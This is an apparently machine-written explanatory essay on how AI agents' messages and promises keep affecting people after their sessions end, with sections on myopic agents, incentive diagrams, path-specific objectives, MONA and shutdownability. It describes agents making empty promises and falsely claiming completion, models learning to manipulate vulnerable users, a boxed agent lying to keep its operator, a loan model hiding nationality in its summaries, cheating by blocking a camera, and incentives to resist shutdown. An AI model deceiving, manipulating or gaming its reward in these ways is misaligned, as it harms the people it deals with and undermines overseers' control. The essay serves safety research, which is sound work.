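# How AI agents' messages and commitments to people keep having effects after the session ends

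## How an agent's message outlasts its session

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can also use tools to run code, fill in web forms, make payments and send email. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term similarly. An agent takes many steps on a single instruction, often with nobody watching each one, and some of those steps reach people who never asked to deal with a machine. These people may act on an agent's message weeks later, when the agent is no longer running.

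In each session, someone gives an agent a task, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and then it stops. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic's engineers wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers get around this by letting the agent keep written notes. The operator (whoever runs the agent and controls its accounts) may also have a log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that logs everything that happens in a session, and the log survives even if the software running the agent crashes.

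An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as a relation among a principal, an agent and a third party the agent deals with. An AI agent can have several principals at once. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

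In an invented example, a housing charity asks an agent to organise a one-day conference for 14 May. On a Tuesday in February, the agent emails the manager of a hall, tells her to expect 120 people and accepts the hire terms. It also promises a speaker a £600 fee, asks a volunteer to recruit others to staff the doors, and posts an announcement on a public events site. At five o'clock that day the charity switches the agent off and never starts it again, but almost all the effects of those four messages come later.

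Messages like these make up a small part of what agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because nearly half the sample was software engineering and Claude classified the actions from limited context. The share of actions is also a poor guide to the share of consequences. The conference agent might make two hundred tool calls that afternoon, comparing halls and checking calendars, and only four of them would still affect anyone in May.

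### From delivery to onward transmission

A message has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. It arrives, the recipient comes to believe something or feel bound by it, and the recipient acts. The recipient may also pass the message, or a belief drawn from it, to other people.

| Stage | Hall manager | Speaker | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Receives the booking | Receives the offer of £600 | Receives the request |
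| Belief or felt obligation | Thinks 120 people are coming | Expects the fee and feels he should keep the day free | Feels she ought to help |
| Action | Turns away a wedding party | Declines another invitation and buys a train ticket | Rings eight friends |
| Onward transmission | Tells a caterer to plan for 120 | Mentions the conference to colleagues, two of whom register | One friend forwards the request to a choir |

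The operator can stop any message before delivery, because the model does not send anything itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). The operator can revoke that program's password or close the account, whatever the model has written. Some products also require a person's approval. Meta's assistant Muse, for example, asks permission before it sends a message or makes a purchase (*Avatar Intelligence*, 2026).

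Many agents don't ask for approval before sending email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Some browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk points such as logins and payments, and some office agents started whenever a new email came in and ran with no person involved. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that her assistant had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her, though she described the email as innocuous (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*).

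Once the email has arrived, the charity has a copy in the sent folder and perhaps an entry in the log, but it can no longer change what the speaker received. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, so switching the agent off now would not end all its effects. If the agent had queued a reminder to the speaker for April, the charity could cancel it, but it cannot take back the email the speaker read in February.

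The record of what a message leads people to believe is less complete. The charity learns what the hall manager thinks only if she writes back and somebody reads the agent's inbox. It also may not know who she thinks wrote to her. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default of telling outsiders they were dealing with an AI. The volunteer may well think a member of staff emailed her, and feel obliged to that nonexistent colleague.

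The charity has a record of what the volunteer and the other recipients did only when their actions involved its own affairs, such as an invoice or a registration. It has no record of the wedding party that the hall turned away. The charity can still intervene, but only by writing to people and asking them to stop, and this second message has to reach the volunteer before she makes the phone call.

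After that, the charity does not even have a list of names. The choir members are strangers to it who heard about the conference from a friend of a friend. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents. Among those in which agents had more autonomy, they found harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. These incidents show that agents' effects reach outsiders. They can't be used to estimate how often messages have such effects, because the collection consists of publicly reported failures of all sorts and, as Wang and colleagues conclude, incident records do not capture the interaction in which things went wrong.

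### People and software as carriers

An agent's effects can also persist through software after a session ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including stored memories, tasks the agent can resume, permissions it retains, and changes to its environment that remain when it is not observing them. Those changes can remain even if the agent loses all its stored memories.

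The operator can reach most of the software. It can cancel a scheduled job, revoke an account's credentials, and edit or delete a memory file, as Anthropic's *Memory tool* allows. Anthropic's engineers even treat the containers in which agents run code as interchangeable, replacing one whenever it fails. But nobody else can open and edit the volunteer's memory, and she will retell the request in her own words, perhaps wrongly. Her loyalties to her friends, her family and the charity may lead her to drop the request or to take it much further than the agent asked. The charity may tell her the plan has changed and ask her to stop, but it has no right to make her forget the request or to forbid her to talk to her friends. Her judgement can also help contain a mistake. A scheduled job with the wrong date in it will run on that date, whereas the volunteer may notice that 14 May clashes with a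 local election and ring the office.

Engineers have given rather little attention to cleaning up the effects that remain after an agent's session ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, groups sent messages with payments and deleted files as effects that often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works it coded, 27 offered a mechanism for rolling anything back.

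### What keeps each kind of message alive

The conference agent's messages last for different reasons and would stop having effects in different ways. The figure of 120 guests is information, so it lasts as long as the hall manager believes it. A better figure from a source she trusts would replace it, and after 14 May it hardly matters. Some information is much harder to undo. Vogel points out that a mistaken purchase may be refundable, while an intimate disclosure cannot be taken back. If the agent had told the hall manager why last year's organiser left the charity, no later email would make her forget it.

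The effect of a request depends on the recipient's willingness. The volunteer can ignore the email, or help for a week and lose interest, and the effect then stops with her. But once she has told her friends she will meet them at the doors at eight, she has made a promise of her own, which doesn't depend on how she feels about the agent's email.

Promises last because somebody expects them to be kept. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a standard definition from the theory of software agents, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. For the fee, the creditor is the speaker, the action is paying £600 and the condition is that he gives the talk. The natural debtor is the charity, since the agent wrote on its behalf. If the agent had added "I'll send you the programme on Friday",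 it would have been promising to do something itself on a day when it will not be running.

Tang and colleagues call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out, so anyone who knows the set-up can spot one as soon as the agent makes it. They gave models 293 requests like "remind me tomorrow". Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their own set-up, failed in 45.9% of responses. Mostly they promised things they could never do, and sometimes they claimed to have done them already. The automated checker was too strict with some replies, but even the most cautious count is 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%, though it also did the grading. When Tang and colleagues told the small models in plain sentences that they would not run again until the user wrote, failures fell to 25.0%. All these promises were to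 the agent's own user. The speaker is in a worse position than a user because he can't see that the agent has stopped, and his expectation is just as strong whether or not anyone can meet it.

Switching the agent off doesn't release anyone from its promise either. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) borrow a rule from the philosophy of promising that a promise can be cancelled by the person it is owed to or by someone that person authorises. They add anyone the operator's policy allows to cancel it. By default, the charity's treasurer therefore cannot cancel the promise to the speaker by deciding that £600 is too much. Models both drop promises they should keep and carry out promises that have been cancelled. In a simulated workplace chat with no stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a promise to one colleague in 83% of runs when a different colleague told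 it to, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out a promise in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had directly cancelled it.

The hall booking is an agreement in which each side now owes the other something, and a side that breaks it risks a lawsuit or, among people who know each other, a bad reputation. In ordinary agency law, as *AI Agents and the Law* describes it, a completed deal binds the principal and the third party, and the agent is no longer involved. If principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody would risk dealing with their agents. Whether courts treat software the same way is a separate legal question with its own rulings, but the hall manager is unlikely to care that the agent that made the booking has since been switched off.

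The announcement on the events site can keep having effects for as long as it stays up, even if nobody remembers it or feels bound by it. Somebody could first read it in April, two months after the session, and start at the first stage as though the agent had just written to them. The charity can take the post down if it still controls the account, but that won't remove any screenshots.

### Late effects, intentions and whose aim people serve

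Three claims about agents' lasting influence need quite different evidence, but both people who worry about that influence and people who dismiss the worry tend to confuse them. One is that a message has late effects. To support it, an investigator has to compare what happened after the session ended with what would have happened without the message. A reliable way to do this is to pick at random which volunteers get the email and count recruits in both groups a month later. The result would not show what the agent intended, since even an email sent to the wrong address by accident can have late effects.

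It is a further claim that the agent intended those effects. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" as shorthand and do not mean to credit software with human-like intentions. One workable definition is that an agent intended a later effect if that effect made a difference to which message it produced. An investigator could test this by running the agent many times, changing only whether the later effect would help with its task, and checking whether the message changes. Logs also help where they exist, and 10 of the 30 agents in the index provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. But logs can be too sparse to show what an agent did, as happened in an exercise Vogel describes, in which her organisation, EqualAI, had senior executives work through a simulated crisis at a mock company. Because the case was simulated, it does not show how common the problem is.

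Even a positive result would not show whose purpose the agent was serving. The conference agent was aiming at something in May because the charity had asked it to fill a hall in May. The case would be different if the agent had written to the volunteer to get something nobody had assigned it, such as being switched back on. Whether an agent built for short sessions would have any incentive to do that is a question for formal theory.

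The last claim is that people serve the agent's aim and not their own. Neither late effects nor intentions establish this. The hall manager turned away the wedding because she runs a business and thought she had a customer. The volunteer rang her friends because she cares about housing, and she might have done the same after seeing a poster in a shop window. When her own reasons and the agent's aim both favour the same action, we can't tell from her behaviour which is motivating her, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the two differ. Suppose the charity tells her that the conference is off. If she keeps recruiting because the agent's email said it was important, she is carrying the agent's aim forward. If she keeps recruiting because the eight friends have decided to start a tenants' group, the aim is theirs, even though the email still had a late effect.

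## Theory: do session-bound agents gain by influencing people?

Theorists say an agent has an incentive to bring something about if doing so can raise its objective, the quantity that its training or planning maximises. That quantity can depend on events after the session ends. The conference agent ran for a single afternoon, but if its developer had trained it on how full such halls turned out to be, the volunteer's phone calls in March would have counted towards its score. A myopic agent's objective, by contrast, covers only what happens within a fixed short period. One detailed argument that such an agent has nothing to gain from the outside world uses the example of an imaginary computer in a sealed room.

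### The agent in the sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent they call BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a reinforcement learner, which means that it chooses actions to earn a numerical reward. It works in episodes of *m* steps. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and a human operator sitting in the room types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. At step *j* of an episode the agent picks the actions that maximise

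V = E[r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)],

the expected sum of the rewards still to come in that episode. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of zero for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

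Cohen and colleagues worried about an agent capable enough to take control of its own reward, which might mean gaining power over the people who provide it. BoMAI would have no use for such power, because nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it was trying to maximise. It might be able to persuade the operator to wire money somewhere that evening, but the transfer would not increase V.

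Turning this intuition into a theorem takes more work, because the agent has to learn how its world operates and might learn it wrongly. Suppose it works out that its reward is a number in the computer's memory. It could then hypothesize that if it tricked the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the right memory cell, its reward for the current episode would turn out to be the maximum. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits everything the agent has seen exactly as well as the truth does, so experience alone won't rule it out.

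Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making such hypotheses improbable from the start. A model of both the room and the outside world should need more memory than a model of the room alone. So they give a world-model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth as much weight as one that doesn't.

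The theorem rests on two stated assumptions. The first, "prior support", is that the world-models the agent considers include the true environment, and the policies it considers include that of a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes so that the agent can learn. The second, "space requirements", is that any sufficiently accurate world-model must use more memory than the true one if it makes an episode's rewards depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. Cohen and colleagues also take for granted that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless world-models and stays with them approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

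These conditions are demanding. To satisfy prior support, the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it, and Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable". As evidence for the memory assumption, they report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of game-like tasks. That is encouraging but falls far short of establishing the assumption. The guarantee also applies only in the limit. For the early episodes, they argue informally that the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

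### The operator walks out changed

Under this argument, the agent has no reason to value what the operator does after he leaves the room. It does value highly what he thinks while he is still there, because he enters its reward. Cohen and colleagues accept this. The agent therefore has an incentive to give a convincing answer, but it has an incentive to give a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

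In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion that Cohen started about the proposal, Wei Dai objected to calling the agent "benign" when it would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. In Dai's example, an operator types in some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. He does, but if the agent tells him so, he will leave to get it. If forty steps remain, worth an average of 0.8 each, the agent loses 32 points by telling the truth and none by falsely reassuring him. Cohen conceded that the agent suits only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving.

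The agent lied to keep the operator in his chair. When he goes home an hour later and ignores his appendicitis, the agent gains nothing, because that harm is only a by-product of the lie. So an agent can have a lasting influence on someone without any incentive to make it last.

Cohen and colleagues consider that the agent could affect the world by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, once he is outside. They discuss blackmail, in which the agent threatens some outside damage unless he gives it a high reward, and say he can defeat any such threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This seems right for blackmail, because a person who has received a threat knows about it. It is much less help to somebody who believes he is healthy, or who is carrying a faulty bridge design that he thinks is sound. For faulty solutions they suggest trial and error, which works if people discover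 the fault before they build the bridge. They can then go back in and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

One commenter in the same discussion distinguished an agent that believes it can't influence the world from one that actually can't, and wondered how much safety the belief alone would provide. The agent's incentives depend on the belief. If outside events can't affect its reward in its world-model, it won't plan around them. But what the operator does still affects his family, whatever the agent believes about them.

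### With email, whoever can answer in time matters

The argument fails if the agent keeps the same objective but works outside the box with an email account, because it depended on nothing getting out before the agent had received its rewards. An email sent at ten can bring a reply at eleven, and the agent's score may not be final until five. Anyone who can reply by five can therefore affect the score, as the operator could, so the agent may gain by influencing them.

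Myopia still limits the people an agent gains by influencing to those whose responses arrive in time to affect its score. If the conference agent's score closed at the end of its one afternoon, the agent would gain from persuading the hall manager to confirm by four o'clock. It would gain nothing from the choir members, who would still hear about the event weeks later.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and the training directly rewarded their approval, we can't infer from this result how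 often a deployed email agent would do this. But the result makes it hard to argue that a short horizon keeps people safe from an agent they are talking to.

Promises are especially useful to a myopic agent. For example, a gym that charges £40 a month might give an agent a list of 1,000 people who once asked about joining. The agent gets the list on Monday and scores one point for each person who signs up by 5 p.m. on Friday. An ordinary email would bring in 50 members, while an offer of half price for a year would bring in 80.

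| | Ordinary email | Half price for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups by Friday (the agent's score) | 50 | 80 |
| Monthly fee | £40 | £20 |
| Fees over twelve months | £24,000 | £19,200 |

The discount is worth 30 points to the agent but loses the gym £4,800. Over the year, the 30 extra members pay £7,200, but the 50 who would have joined anyway pay £12,000 less than they would have at full price. This assumes that everybody stays for the year and that extra members cost nothing to serve. If each extra member costs the gym £5 a month, the loss grows to £6,600.

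None of that affects the score, so the agent has no reason to limit the discount to a year. If offering half price for life would bring in 85 people, that email would score higher. The score also doesn't depend on whether the gym keeps its word, so the agent keeps its 80 points even if the manager cancels the discount on Monday. The offer works by Friday only because the customers look further ahead than the agent does and expect eleven more cheap months after the first. An agent scored only on this week's results can therefore gain by making commitments that people value for their later benefits.

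### Tracing incentives with diagrams

A causal influence diagram makes this kind of reasoning more systematic. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used such diagrams to ask which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to observe or control, and Cohen and colleagues borrowed their conventions to draw the sealed room. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the score it maximises), and the rest for everything else that matters. Arrows show what causally affects what. For the gym, the important arrows are:

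- offer → customers' expectations → sign-ups by Friday → score
- offer → next year's fees

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an instrumental control incentive to capture the idea of influencing something as a means to an end. Suppose an agent that is already acting optimally could choose a decision purely for its effect on some variable X, while everything else stayed as its actual decision had left it. The agent has this incentive on X if that choice would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it was following. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the utility.

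The gym's agent can therefore have an incentive to control what customers expect. It has no incentive to control next year's fees, because no arrow leads from the fees back to its score, but the gym still loses the £4,800. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition excludes side effects, and that every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way without any incentive to do so. This is the gym's situation if the two emails above are the only options.

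*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links these paths to intention. In its formal account, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This fits the rough test of intention given earlier, which is whether a later effect made any difference to the message the agent produced. The Friday agent may well intend its customers to expect a cheap year, but it does not intend the gym's loss, just as BoMAI does not intend the appendicitis.

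The diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them has to know where the arrows go. That is easy enough when one operator types in the reward, but harder when the agent sends an email that the recipient may forward to people the designer has never heard of.

### Removing the incentive to act through someone's preferences

Once designers identify an incentive to influence people, they can try to remove it. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. Posts that stir up strong emotions may make a user's clicks easier to predict, so the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system still gains from showing people what they like, but no longer gains from changing what they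 like. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences and exclude the effects of posts already seen.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. The designer names the "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent then evaluates each possible action by the return it would bring if the delicate parts developed as they would have under some default action. The calculation therefore excludes any benefit that comes from changing the delicate parts.

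Suppose the gym's agent could raise sign-ups from 80 to 90 by adding the false line "only five places left", which makes readers anxious. The gym declares anxiety delicate and takes the email without the line as its default. The agent must now score the email with the line as though readers were only as anxious as the default email would make them. Both emails score 80, so the agent gains nothing by adding the line.

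The designer has to estimate that 80, though, because the actual sign-ups don't reveal it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot in general identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions. Agents that write to people raise a further difficulty of their own, because an email works almost entirely by changing what somebody believes. If the gym treated every belief as delicate, the agent would get no credit for telling people the opening hours, so the gym has to decide which changes of belief are acceptable ways to get sign-ups. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and two gyms seem unlikely to make it the same way.

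Farquhar and colleagues ran two simulations that bear on whether removing an agent's incentive to influence people also removes its effect on them. In one, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay put, so it takes the long route.

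They then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It wouldn't push the person into the river on purpose to clear the path, but when it knocked them in by accident, it took the short route. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this behavior. It is less comfortable when the agent sends messages, because an agent with no incentive to create a misunderstanding could still make use of one. For example, the volunteer may believe that a member of staff wrote to her, even though nobody intended her to think so.

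The other simulation was a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, and a recommender that predicts well speeds it up by showing people the same topics more often. The drift was built into the simulation, so we can't use its size to estimate the effect on real readers. But the result shows that removing the incentive to influence people can reduce influence without eliminating it.

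How much the remainder matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they say this could fail if the content a person finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable. For email, researchers would need to measure how much messages change people and for how long.

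Designers could go further and give the agent an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) warn against confusing this with giving the agent no incentive to change them. They often prefer an agent with no incentive to change preferences, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A separate family of proposals penalizes side effects, which discourages the preference change itself.

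### How training can restore a longer horizon

So far the agent's objective has been short-sighted by design. Krueger and colleagues show that a designer can seem to do everything required to achieve this and still fail. They study "auto-induced distributional shift", in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it will meet later. A recommender causes it when its articles alter readers' tastes, and an email agent causes it when this week's messages alter who replies next week. A learner could do better by exploiting such changes. They call this incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it.

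In their simplest test for reinforcement learners, an agent plays a game against its past self. It cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. An agent that considers only its current reward should defect every time and average −½ per round, while an agent that also considers future rewards should cooperate and average 0. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it reveals a concern for future rewards that the designer meant to exclude.

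Simple myopic learners defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each still updated only on immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the process copied them.

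Cooperation also persisted without selection over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues tested a single learner, outside any population, that estimated the immediate value of each action from experience and occasionally acted at random. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly came with a reward of 0 and defection with −½. The learner therefore estimated the two actions to be about equally good, though cooperation was worse in any given round.

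The same could happen at the gym. Suppose the owner has twenty branches, runs a different version of the agent at each, and scores each version only on the current week's results. Every Friday the owner replaces the worst four versions with copies of the best four. A version that is patient with people who aren't ready to join will lose some points this week and gain more next week, so the patient versions may spread over a few months, even though nobody told any version to care about next week. That might be good for the customers. But the process would equally favour a version whose emails left people confused about how to cancel, if confused people were easier to sell to the following week.

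Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used as the model for theirs. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training produced a larger shift in interests only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. This suggests that weaker recommenders were too poor at the task to exploit changes in users' interests.

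They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that invests in the future leaves the benefit to a rival. At the gym, each version would move to a different branch every week. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, with a few exceptions in small populations. In the news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that it reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning, but eventually increased it, because the recommenders ended up more accurate. They think it failed partly because learners return to the same environment after a few steps, so some of the incentive remains.

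*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) isolates a loop of this general kind in language models that keep learning from text as they go. When a model learned from text it had written itself, its output became almost entirely repetitive. When a frozen copy of the original model did the writing and a separate copy did the learning, 98.3% of the damage disappeared in the smaller of two models and 98.8% in the larger. So most of the harm came from the model's changes feeding back into its own future training text, and very little from the text being machine-made. The experiment involved only text, but a similar loop would form through people if a company trained each new version of an agent on replies from customers whom the previous version had already influenced.

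### Myopic training on language models

The gym could try to repair its score by having a supervisor read each email before it goes out and estimate the fees it will bring in over the year. The supervisor would then look ahead, while the agent still counted only this week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind and tested it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be, but not for any reward that comes later. *MONA* proves that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards, but not later ones.

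In one test, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It wrote that a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English teacher's low disposable income needed "careful consideration". Under MONA, the model did not do this, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

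The researchers then changed where the approval came from. A separate, frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The smuggling came back, even though the model being trained was not rewarded for the results of its own later steps. The frozen model's decision now counted towards its present reward, so it learned to slant its summaries to influence that decision. An agent writing to someone who will answer by Friday is in a similar situation, although the reader here was software.

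The gym should therefore score emails on the supervisor's forecast and never on what the customers went on to do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in *MONA* that the method still leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The supervisor, like the operator, is then someone the agent could gain by influencing.

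They also concede that myopic training removes one reason for long-term plans but does not guarantee that the model has none. Language models learn to write by predicting one word at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. If other training has given a model a settled character, it might pursue aims that its rewards never encouraged. An agent that gets no reward for keeping in touch with the volunteer could therefore still write to her in April, because conscientious organisers do so in the correspondence it learned from.

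Good forecasts are also hard to get. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the simplest of the original tests, a grid game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval produced none and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, and Heath attributes the failures to too little learning. Similarly, a supervisor at the gym who predicted fees badly might end up with an agent that makes no ruinous promises but signs up very few people.

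## Theory: shutdown, side effects and persuaded people

A charity that wants a full hall in May may need an agent that plans as far ahead as May, so a short horizon won't suit it. It might settle for being able to stop the agent whenever it likes. An agent is shutdownable if its operator can stop it and it neither resists nor works around the attempt. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five things that this requires of an agent with a shutdown button:

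- It stops when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It creates subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it gets on with its ordinary task.

A subagent is a program that an agent gives part of its task, and a successor is a program that takes over from the agent. Without the fourth requirement, the button might stop one program and leave others running. Researchers still use the list, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as a definition of corrigibility, the broader property of accepting correction. But Soares and colleagues were thinking of machines, and an agent with an email account can also get people to do its work.

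### Whether a persuaded person counts as a subagent

The volunteer rang her friends after the conference agent had stopped. If the agent had started a second program to make the same calls, the fourth requirement would oblige that program to stop when the agent did. The requirement exists so that stopping an agent stops its work, and handing the work to a person defeats that purpose just as well. An agent trying to keep a project going may even do better to use a person, since the charity can delete a program but doesn't have that control over a volunteer.

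However, Soares and colleagues wrote about agents that a system constructs, and the volunteer is not one. She has her own aims and could have ignored the email. Worse, if she had to obey a shutdown command, the charity would gain a power over her that it has no right to. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, defines a variant of corrigibility and shows that it preserves human autonomy. A rule that made people shut down on request would seem to conflict with that result.

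A steward the agent hires for the day is a slightly different case because she has agreed to take instructions about the work. The charity can therefore tell her to go home, though it may still owe her pay for the shift.

The objections seem right about the person, but they don't solve the problem. It makes more sense to apply the requirement to the agent's message. The agent should write to people so that the charity can still reach them and call off the work. Its email to the volunteer would name the office, explain how she would hear of a cancellation and ask her to tell her friends the same. An email urging her to carry on whatever the office said would violate the requirement, even though she would be free to do so for her own reasons. The rest of *Corrigibility* doesn't cover this, because its ban on manipulation and deception protects only the agent's programmers.

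Getting an agent to write such emails is harder than it looks. Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which gives the agent one utility function for its ordinary task, U(N), and another for shutting down properly, U(S). If someone presses the button, the agent receives U(S) plus a correction:

f = E[U(N) if nobody presses] − E[U(S) if somebody presses]

The agent calculates the correction f separately for each action it might take beforehand. The correction makes each action worth the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent has no reason to use resources to change the odds of a press. Unfortunately, it also cancels any influence U(S) would have on the agent's choice of that earlier action. Suppose a plain email brings in 8 helpers on average, and one with a line about cancellations brings in 7.9 because the line puts a few people off.

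| | Plain email | Email with the line |
|---|---|---|
| U(N), if nobody presses | 8 | 7.9 |
| U(S), if somebody presses | 2 | 10 |
| Correction f | 6 | −2.1 |
| Total if somebody presses | 8 | 7.9 |

The line makes shutdown go far better, but the agent leaves it out to gain a tenth of a helper. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't give up anything, however small, to make the machines halt when the button is pressed. They also don't want the agent to put ensuring obedience above everything else, since it might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The conference agent, for example, could spend the whole afternoon phoning the volunteer to check that she would stop.

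### An agent that doesn't care when it stops

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different approach, starting from a problem with ordinary preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between stopping today with £100 raised and stopping tomorrow with £200 raised. If its preferences are complete in the economist's sense, one more pound tomorrow would make it prefer to stop tomorrow. A useful fundraising agent cares about every pound, so it will almost always prefer one stopping time to another, which gives it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

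Thornley therefore proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers £300 by tomorrow to £200 by tomorrow, but has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends today, however much money is involved. People have milder gaps in their preferences. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

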